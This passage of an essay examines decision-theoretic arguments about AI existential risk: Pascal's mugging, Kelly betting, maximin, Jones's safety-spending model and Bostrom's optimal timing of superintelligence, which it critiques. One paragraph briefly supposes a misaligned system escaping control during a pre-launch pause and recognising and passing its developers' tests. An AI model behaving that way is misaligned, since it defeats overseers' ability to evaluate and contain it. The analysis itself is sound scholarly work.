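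Such corrections can reverse a practical conclusion. Thorstad reworked a published cost estimate for a $250 billion program against biological catastrophes. Under one set of assumptions, the original estimate was $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. When he allowed for a 20 percent risk of extinction per century and assumed that the program would reduce biological risk only in the present century, the estimate rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

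A reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, points out that the risk need not stay constant, because advanced technology might reduce it to almost nothing. If there is a 10 percent chance that such safety is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity would live long enough to reach it, Bostrom's figure shrinks only a hundredfold, and a one-in-a-million risk still means an expected loss of 100 million lives. One commenter answered that this changes the argument, because it now relies on a technology powerful enough to remove every other danger. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept the revised argument.

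The reply is right that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high, and Thorstad is right that 10¹⁶ is not a conservative estimate. But the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Even counting only people now alive, a risk anywhere near 1 percent means tens of millions of expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future generations, but now considers it an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

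### When tiny probabilities decide everything

The usual objection to expected value is that it can make remote possibilities outweigh everything else. Häggström thinks that each time he crosses a street, the chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe is greater than one in 10³⁰. One of Bostrom's estimates is that the future could contain 10⁵² lives, assuming that people will mostly exist as computer simulations of human brains. Multiplying the two gives more than 10²² expected deaths for each street crossed, so taking the calculation literally would rule out almost any ordinary activity.

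Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's (2009) version, *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger without a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected return for the wallet about 100 days. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, so he hands it over.

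The mugger's trick works because Pascal sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, so the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. Pascal could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but many tiny risks can add up to a large one. He could instead limit how much value an outcome can have, but then, past some point, saving more lives would count for almost nothing. Decision theorists have not agreed on a solution.

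The post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a more practical answer. Its title refers to Pascal's argument that a chance of eternal bliss makes it worth believing in God. Pascal overlooked the possibility that another god might punish him for choosing the wrong religion. Similarly, anyone who acts on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of doing good has to consider equally remote chances that the same act does harm. Speculative plans also tend to look better than they are, because the plan with the highest rough estimate is often the one whose value was overestimated most.

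None of this is much use against a stated risk of 1 or 10 percent, because people reason about such chances all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that about 1 percent of Americans are in prison and about 1 percent of people have red hair. The post argues that even a one-in-a-million chance can justify ordinary precautions. Pilots train for engine failures that most of them will never face, and the post estimates that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure.

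However, a high risk does not fully answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, because the relevant probability is the probability that an action makes a difference. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss in favor of heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the chance that the stranger can influence the toss is negligible, so handing over the wallet would still be foolish.

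That probability may be substantial for governments, since they can pass laws that bind every developer in their territory. It is much smaller for one person, although Thornley thinks it is still large enough, because most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone with influence. A commenter added that small contributions add up, since 10,000 people who each reduce the risk by one in a million would together reduce it by one percentage point. An action can also increase the risk, so only its net effect counts.

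The charge of mugging is harder to answer when people argue that even the slightest reduction in existential risk outweighs any other good because the future might contain septillions of people. The small probability in this argument is the chance that such a future ever arrives, and a high risk from AI makes that chance even smaller. The charge therefore applies to arguments that depend on astronomical numbers, but not to a government's case for removing a 1 percent risk to its living citizens when it has a realistic way to do so.

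### Bets that stake everything

Expected value can also recommend a series of bets that almost certainly ends in ruin. Suppose a player can bet on a coin that lands her way 60 percent of the time. A win doubles the stake and a loss wipes it out, so each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. If she stakes everything ten times in a row, her expected wealth grows about sixfold. But her chance of having anything left is

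0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent.

The whole of the expected gain comes from that rare case, in which she has 1,024 times what she started with.

Gamblers and investors avoid losing everything by using the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake. For an even-money bet on a coin that wins 60 percent of the time, it gives 20 percent. A player who stakes that share each time and wins six of ten bets ends up about 22 percent richer, and if she loses all ten, she still has money to bet.

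*Kelly Bets On Civilization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the idea to technology. It responds to Scott Aaronson's argument that opponents of nuclear power were certain they were saving the world but in fact drove it to burn more fossil fuels. The essay agrees about nuclear power and describes most technologies as excellent bets. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered, and the gains from other inventions far exceeded such losses. A technology that could destroy the world is different, because pursuing it amounts to "betting 100%". If humanity tried ten such technologies, each with an even chance of destroying the world, its chance of surviving them all would be one in 1,024.

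The Kelly criterion rests on a value judgment as well as arithmetic, because it maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, which treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Someone who valued every extra dollar as much as the last would be right to stake everything each time. Taken literally, the criterion would also forbid any risk of ruin, however small the risk and however great the reward. The essay accepts that even the first vaccination carried some tiny risk of this kind. It doesn't conclude that people should never take such a bet, and its author finds the thought of a world that never tries to build AI depressing.

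One could also reply that AI development is a series of small bets rather than a single large one, because developers build one model at a time and can slow down when something goes wrong. This is a good argument for models that could cause only limited harm, but it fails at Carlsmith's first critical try, which developers may not recognize in advance.

### Risk that builds up over many releases

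Avoiding ruin means keeping the total risk low over a whole series of decisions. If developers accepted Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 percent afresh for every model, the total would pass one half after 35 releases:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51 percent.

With several companies each releasing several models a year, that might take only a few years.

People often say this calculation assumes that the releases are independent, as coin tosses are. Without some assumption of that kind, we can conclude very little about the total risk from the 2 percent figure. If all the models share one hidden flaw, so that either every release would be fatal or none would, then surviving the first release means the rest are safe too, and the total risk stays at 2 percent. At the other extreme, if at most one of the 35 releases could ever be fatal, the individual risks add up to 70 percent.

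A situation between the extremes is more realistic, because companies use similar methods. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that those methods are unsound and that each release would then carry a 20 percent risk, but that otherwise there is no risk. The first release then carries a 2 percent risk, as before. But after 35 releases the total is about 10 percent instead of 51 percent, since it can never exceed the chance that the methods are unsound. Ten safe releases would also be good evidence that the methods are sound, and would reduce the risk of the eleventh to about 0.2 percent.

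This reasoning is reassuring only if later models resemble earlier ones. If each new model is more capable, the methods may work for ten releases and fail on the eleventh.

The 51 percent risk can also hold without independence. Suppose a company estimates the risk afresh before each release, taking into account everything that happened before, and correctly arrives at 2 percent every time. The chance of surviving all 35 releases is then 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent, whatever the releases have in common. Only a limit on the series as a whole would prevent the risk from accumulating in this way.

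### Comparing worst cases

The calculations so far require a probability, and there may be no good way to assign one. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether AI is an example. He asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years.

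Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. This is a strict form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before it is proved that it will happen. If the worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst outcome of not building it is a poorer and sicker world than people might have had, someone who follows maximin will not build it.

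Sunstein borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls for when the rule makes sense: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that are hard to accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the odds would sensibly give up the chance of an extra $50.

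AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and arguably the one about probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and a patient waiting for a cure has more at stake than $50. A short delay comes closer to meeting this condition than a permanent ban, because people would give up only a few years of benefits.

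Many economists object that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein disagrees, because the objection assumes probabilities that are missing. He gives more weight to the objection that regulators are rarely so ignorant. They can often give at least a range, which may be enough. If the risk of extinction were between 1 and 5 percent, even the low end would mean 80 million expected deaths. A measure that removed the risk but caused fewer deaths than that would be worth taking wherever in that range the true risk lay. Farber, who writes about American cost-benefit rules, warns that leaving a catastrophe out because nobody can give an exact figure could seriously distort an analysis.

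A more basic problem with maximin is that it gives no reason to prefer either choice when both worst cases are equally bad. Building AI could end in extinction, but so could refusing to build it, for instance through an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped.

Gardiner responds that only credible threats should be considered. That would exclude Bostrom's freak event in a distant galaxy, but probably not an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. Sunstein also points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability. Anyone who then asks which of the two catastrophes is more credible is no longer using maximin.

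Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case "a terrible idea" for most regulation, but described four situations in which it becomes attractive, including one where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another anywhere from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 is something like the difference between life and death. For AI, the difference could be that serious, but the potential gains are also unusually large.

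### Catastrophic tails

That situation is an example of what statisticians call a fat tail, where probability falls only slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Deaths in wars have a fat tail, so a single war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so nobody is twice as tall as average.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that a fat tail can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee themselves one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. Suppose that its value doubles each time their consumption halves, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. The expected value of the extra unit is then

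(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

With a fat tail, the sum of the values weighted by their probabilities grows without limit, so the guarantee is worth any sacrifice. With a thin tail, the probabilities would shrink faster than the values grew, and the sum would be finite.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The tail has to be fat, which Weitzman attributed to people having little data on how variable the climate is. The value of an extra unit of consumption also has to rise without limit as people approach having nothing, and there must be no limit on their losses. If extinction counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman accepted that a practical analysis needs some limit of this kind, and the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

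The result therefore does not show that people should spend without limit to prevent an AI catastrophe. The same reasoning would apply equally to asteroids, pandemics and every other danger whose worst cases are poorly understood, and nobody can spend without limit on all of them. Sunstein adds that new technology may bring "miracles", unlikely but enormous benefits, as well as catastrophes. Weitzman's more modest lesson does apply to AI. When people know little about the extremes, the typical outcome is a poor guide to how much is at stake, and a long record of minor accidents can't show that the extremes are safe to ignore.

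### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

The rules so far are for deciding what to do about a danger. Deciding whether to look into it comes first and requires much weaker evidence. Price (2023) proposes his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the lower the probability at which people should take a risk seriously.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at the company that supplied the booster rockets had spent hours the day before warning that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers first agreed to recommend a delay, then gave way under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers told the physicist Richard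 Feynman that the risk was about one in 100.

Price thinks ignoring a true warning can be far worse than heeding a false one. Emergency rooms examine many people with harmless chest pain because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. He thinks people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI should likewise carry the heavier burden of proof. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price called this attitude "little short of reckless" because the journal could not have had the expertise to be sure the worried scientists were wrong.

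A critic could object that anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and that a very low bar for investigating would let cranks take up all of the investigators' time. Price would presumably reply that we should listen to experts, and some leading AI scientists have given warnings about AI. Investigators can also start with a brief first look and go further only if it doesn't resolve the concern. The *Nature* editorial objected instead that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Price answers that the same institutions can deal with both.

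His principle doesn't justify a ban, because banning a technology costs much more than studying it. Let *L* be the deaths in a catastrophe and *p* its probability. Suppose that an investigation has a chance *a* of preventing the catastrophe and uses money that could have saved *K* lives elsewhere. Suppose that a ban would certainly prevent it, but would cost *B* lives by keeping new treatments from patients. By expected value, the investigation is worthwhile if

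*p* > *K* / (*a* × *L*),

and the ban is worthwhile if

*p* > *B* / *L*.

If *K* is 1,000 lives, *a* is 1 percent, *B* is 80 million lives and *L* is 8 billion lives (all invented values), people should investigate the danger when the probability of losing everything is above one in 80,000, but ban the technology only when it is above 1 percent. At probabilities between those two thresholds, someone can consistently demand research into the danger and oppose a ban.

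Price blurs this distinction at one point. He calculates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests that figure as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That would limit what people may do, so it needs an argument about what they would give up by not doing it, which his case for a low bar doesn't include.

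## How much is it worth giving up to reduce the risk, and could delay cost more?

People can reduce the risk by spending money or by waiting. Money spent on safety research can't be spent on anything else, and while people wait for safer AI, some of them will die of diseases that AI might have cured. An economist has modelled the spending, and a philosopher has modelled the delay. Both count only people alive today, so neither depends on the vast numbers of future people that Thorstad disputes. Their conclusions seem to conflict, because the economist wants far more spending on safety and the philosopher often finds it better to accept a high risk of extinction than to wait long.

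### The value of avoiding a 1 percent risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford University starts from a figure that American agencies routinely use when they set safety rules. They value an average American's life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than the average American produces in a year. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the payment over that time, at something like 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

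Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. He accepts that 4 percent may not have been the right amount, but the response shows that a rich country will pay a lot to avoid a fairly small chance of death.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk entirely, which no program could promise, so the calculation also needs a measure of what the money achieves. Suppose that each person spends *x* on safety and *c* on everything else. They are spending the right amount when the last dollar for safety buys exactly a dollar's worth of survival. Rearranged, that condition becomes

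*x* / *c* = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. He expresses the value of life in years of consumption. Since the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The result is

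0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or roughly 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones regards this as a low estimate because he chose cautious values for all three factors.

His full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In the baseline case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. It falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the average best level was 8.1 percent.

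In 33.1 percent of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing on reducing the risk. This happens when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, spending nothing would become the best choice if the risk were 0.1 percent, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

### A problem with the result

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year is more than the simple calculation would justify. Over ten years, it would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person, and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 a person. The program would cost about $40 million for each life it saved in expectation, four times the value Jones puts on a life.

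The cause appears to be that the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times as valuable as it should. With both in the same unit, the best choice is to spend nothing in the baseline and in most of the simulations. If the spending is to last ten years, the 1.8 percent needs a similar correction, to about 0.18 percent a year.

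The $100,000 figure itself is sound, and it can be used without the model to test whether spending is worthwhile. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. That is worth paying if it lowers the chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. If the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, removing a sixtieth of it would be enough. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a smaller amount, $100 billion a year, easy to justify. Over ten years, that spending would have to remove only about 3 percent of a 1 percent risk.

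These demands seem modest, but nobody knows whether the money would meet them. Effectiveness is the least known of the three inputs. Regulators have long valued lives, and surveys at least give a range for the risk, but Jones has no data on how far a billion dollars of safety work would reduce it. He defends his 0.01 only as plausible, and says in his slides that the calculation is incomplete until this question is answered. The first few billion dollars might do a lot of good, but they might do none if alignment proves too hard, or even some harm if the research helped developers build stronger systems sooner.

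Jones has not lowered his recommendation. He said in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put it at 1 percent of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. The simple sum supports spending on that scale if the risk is several percent and safety work is reasonably effective, but it doesn't support spending 15.8 percent of GDP when the risk is 1 percent.

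### Would more wealth justify the risk?

The spending model assumes that developers will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked whether they should build it. In the paper's central thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

How much risk people should accept depends on how much they would gain from being richer. If every doubling of income improves their lives by the same amount, they should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. The limit falls to 2 percent or less if each doubling is worth less than the last. Jones explains that people who already live well have little use for a fourth television and would prefer more years to enjoy what they have.

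The limit rises again if AI also saves lives. Even the cautious people in the second case should accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI would cut death rates in half. The comparison is then between lives saved and lives lost, and a death from cancer for lack of a cure counts as much as a death caused by AI. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

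On this analysis, the case for taking large risks with AI depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his argument on a medical analogy. He thinks developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than like Russian roulette, as people often suggest, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway, most of them within a few decades. He considers only the interests of existing people here, although his earlier work did much to make future generations central to the subject.

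He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that worked as intended could develop treatments that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any given year. If that chance never rose with age, people would live for another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Now suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability *p*. A launch raises life expectancy if

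(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is the same as *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit is lower but still high if the medical gain is much smaller. Suppose people could expect to live another 60 years after a successful launch, rather than 1,400, and 40 years without one. A launch would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk was below 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%. At that limit, people would be accepting a one-in-three chance of immediate death for everyone in return for 20 more years if all went well.

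The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every year of life as equally valuable, however far off. On that assumption, a coin toss that either doubles a person's remaining years or kills them immediately is a fair bet. Bostrom himself notes that few people would take it, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Discounting later years also lowers the limit on acceptable risk. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 and 40 expected years about 18, so the limit falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

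### How long is it worth waiting?

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year. But with 40 years left on average, each person has a 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, chance of dying while waiting a year and missing the benefits.

Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if the risk falls by more percentage points than people's chance of benefiting falls because some die during the wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 2 points. But 2.5 percent of people would die before they could benefit from a launch with an 80 percent chance of success, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss are almost equal, so the best wait is only about eight months.

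| Starting risk | Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years |

Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years for the last case without discounting. His table lists 14.3, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a mistake.

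Very slow research can favor an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast research keeps the wait short because most of the work is soon done. Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. This effect can disappear if life after the launch would also be better. If it were twice as good, the 29-year wait in the table would drop to zero.

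In the model, if research reduces the risk by a tenth each year and there is no discounting, the best time to launch is when the chance that the launch would kill everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it was at the start. With 3 percent discounting, the best time is when it has fallen to about 15 percent.

### The lives lost through delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay costs 62 million lives. A year's delay also saves lives if it makes extinction less likely. With 8 billion people alive, the two effects balance when the delay lowers the chance of extinction by

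62 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

How hard that is to achieve depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 20 percent, a year of research has to remove only a twenty-fifth of it. If it is 2 percent, the same year has to remove about two fifths, which is much less likely. People who put the same value on every life can therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about the risk. Someone with Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent has a good reason to wait for research that makes steady progress, while someone who thinks the risk is well below 1 percent has almost no reason to wait.

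Bostrom's timing model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, about three times the actual rate of 0.8 percent. It treats people as equally likely to die in any year of their remaining lives, but most deaths come in old age, so the model exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait before launch from eight months to around a decade, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent. The best wait would be a little shorter than this calculation implies, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

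Even 62 million deaths a year is an upper limit, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death and that everyone would get the treatments. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that perhaps only billionaires would get them, in which case average life expectancy would hardly change. If the treatments reached half the world, delay would lead to half as many deaths.

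Other readers complained that Bostrom compares building superintelligence with doing nothing, when less powerful AI or ordinary medical research might also slow aging. He does consider this, and says that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it could make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would live to see it. He judges that large reductions in death rates are unlikely to come quickly, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A government that wanted fewer people to die during a delay could start by funding research on aging.

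### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more elaborate models distinguish the time before anyone can build a superintelligence from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve, nearly halving over those 16 months, and then falls much more slowly.

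If that is right, a pause does the most good after the system is built but before it is launched. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and superintelligence is five years away. If developers could choose their speed, the best plan in this version would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch with a risk of about 10 percent.

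Both the rapid progress in the first months and the idea that the danger begins at launch are assumptions. A misaligned system could try to escape while its developers were still studying it, as could happen on the first route to catastrophe. It might also recognize their tests and pass them, in which case the pause would raise their confidence more than it improved safety. The advice to hurry therefore depends on the developers' ability to keep an unreleased superintelligence under control, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

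Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good:

- If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Development may move to countries or companies that take less care. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into military programs that outsiders can't inspect.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends and people have no time to adapt.
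- A temporary pause may become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits.

He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought any such lead was only a few months.

As one reader pointed out, much of this list describes pauses that fail, so it gives little reason to reject a well-enforced worldwide pause. But a government has to choose before it knows whether a pause will work, so it should weigh the chance of failure. It should also weigh the chance that hurrying goes wrong, including that developers who have raced to build a system won't stop to test it.

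### Whose interests count?

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for haste without taking responsibility for the conclusion. He is alarmed that policymakers might take Bostrom's paper literally, and makes three main objections.

The first objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent, which Häggström would want from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The second is that the analysis ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for those already alive. He thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live longer. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out, because they can't benefit from an early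 launch that kills everyone.

Even a little concern for future generations would lengthen the wait considerably. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait to launch if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. In every case in the original table, the launch would come at least four years later.

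Häggström's third objection is that most people don't want what the model implies they should want. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd, but he cites no survey. Old and seriously ill people might well answer differently, and Bostrom points out that they have the most to gain from an early launch. But Häggström's guess is at least consistent with how little priority societies give to extending life. Overruling people's stated wishes for the sake of their life expectancy requires a justification, and the model doesn't contain one.

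The case for counting only the living has some merit. Another commenter thought it monstrous to let a vast number of possible people outweigh everyone now alive, and reminded readers that their own parents would be among those who die during a delay. That is a good reason not to give future people overwhelming weight, but not a reason to ignore them.

A harsher objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. A commenter pointed out that the model would therefore justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that horrifying, but for anyone who cares at all about the future, a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse,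 because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

Bostrom replied in the comments that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent. He wrote that it is "not meant to show" that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how fairly the benefits and deaths are distributed. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

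His clarification is right about what the calculation can show. But readers could understandably take it otherwise, because he titled the table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk" and wrote in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The clarification also doesn't answer the objection because, as the commenter replied, launching is often optimal at high risks in the later models too. For example, if a 50 percent risk falls by a twentieth each year, the optimal time to launch in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32 percent. In expected deaths, that is equivalent to the certain death of about 2.6 billion people.

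### Combining money and time

Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they answer different questions. Jones assumes that developers will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Bostrom asks when to launch it, taking the pace of safety research as given, though more spending could change that pace.

Suppose that the risk starts at 20 percent and that extra spending makes it fall by half each year instead of by a tenth. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait before launch then grows from eight months to 2.6 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 percent to 3 percent. Life expectancy rises from about 1,120 years to 1,270. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for faster safety research, and to wait longer for its results. Jones leaves open whether any amount of money could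 speed up research that much.

They may still disagree about how fast to build. Bostrom leans towards reaching superintelligence quickly, while Jones raises the possibility in his slides of slowing down, or of concentrating on narrower AI for uses such as medical research. Jones also doubts that companies will choose the right pace on their own. Each can reason that its rivals will race regardless and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps racing too. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for the safety research.

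## How does risk management inside an organization compare?

Jones doubts that AI companies will choose the right pace on their own, but much of what they do about catastrophe comes from a method that banks, airlines and chemical plants have long used to manage risk. The method works well when an organization can absorb the losses from its mistakes and learn from them. An existential catastrophe would make both impossible, though some of the method would still be useful for managing that risk.

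### The standard cycle

ISO 31000, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organization first sets its objectives and its risk appetite, which is the amount of risk it chooses to take to meet them. Its staff then identify what could go wrong, analyze how likely and serious each possibility is, and decide what to do about it. They can avoid a risk by giving up the activity, reduce it with safeguards, transfer part of it to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. After that they monitor the results and revise the plan.

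The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work into four functions. Organizations govern by deciding who is responsible, map the setting in which they will use a system and the people it could affect, measure the risks, and manage them. The framework is voluntary and lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate.

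Suppose a bank that receives 50,000 loan applications a year wants a model to decide them within minutes. The board is willing to lose up to $30 million a year on bad loans but will not tolerate unlawful discrimination. The bank's risk staff notice that the model learned from 20 years of decisions by loan officers, some of whom turned down people from poor neighborhoods who would have repaid. They estimate that the model will wrongly refuse 2 percent of applicants. They avoid part of the risk by not using the model for mortgages, and reduce it by deleting postcodes from the data and having a person check borderline refusals. A contract transfers part of the cost to the supplier by making it pay for some defects, and the board accepts the remaining risk.

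Six months later, loan officers recheck the refusals and find that the model has wrongly turned down 6 percent of applicants, or 1,500 people, most of them from the same few districts. Data on where people shop had revealed where they live. The bank switches the model off, returns decisions to its loan officers and pays the 1,500 people an average of $5,000 each, or $7.5 million total. A regulator fines the bank. The supplier retrains the model, and other banks that read about the fine check their own models.

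The risk staff were wrong by a factor of three, but the cycle still worked because the bank, its customers and its regulator were all there to correct the mistake. Even so, some applicants may have lost a home or a business that $5,000 will not replace. Such cases are common enough that Grey and Segerie list biased lending among the typical local harms of AI. They also cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

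### The same cycle at the scale of humanity

An existential catastrophe differs from the lending model on almost every point that the cycle depends on.

| | A bank's faulty lending model | An existential catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals count? | The bank's, within the law | Everyone's, although a few companies and governments decide |
| Who bears the loss? | Rejected applicants and the bank's shareholders | Everyone alive, and perhaps all later generations |
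| Can anyone insure it? | Yes, in large part | No, because insurers and claimants would be among the victims |
| Do past data exist? | Years of loans and repayments | Only for smaller failures |
| Does anyone survive to revise the plan? | Yes | Nobody after extinction, and nobody with the power to act after permanent disempowerment |
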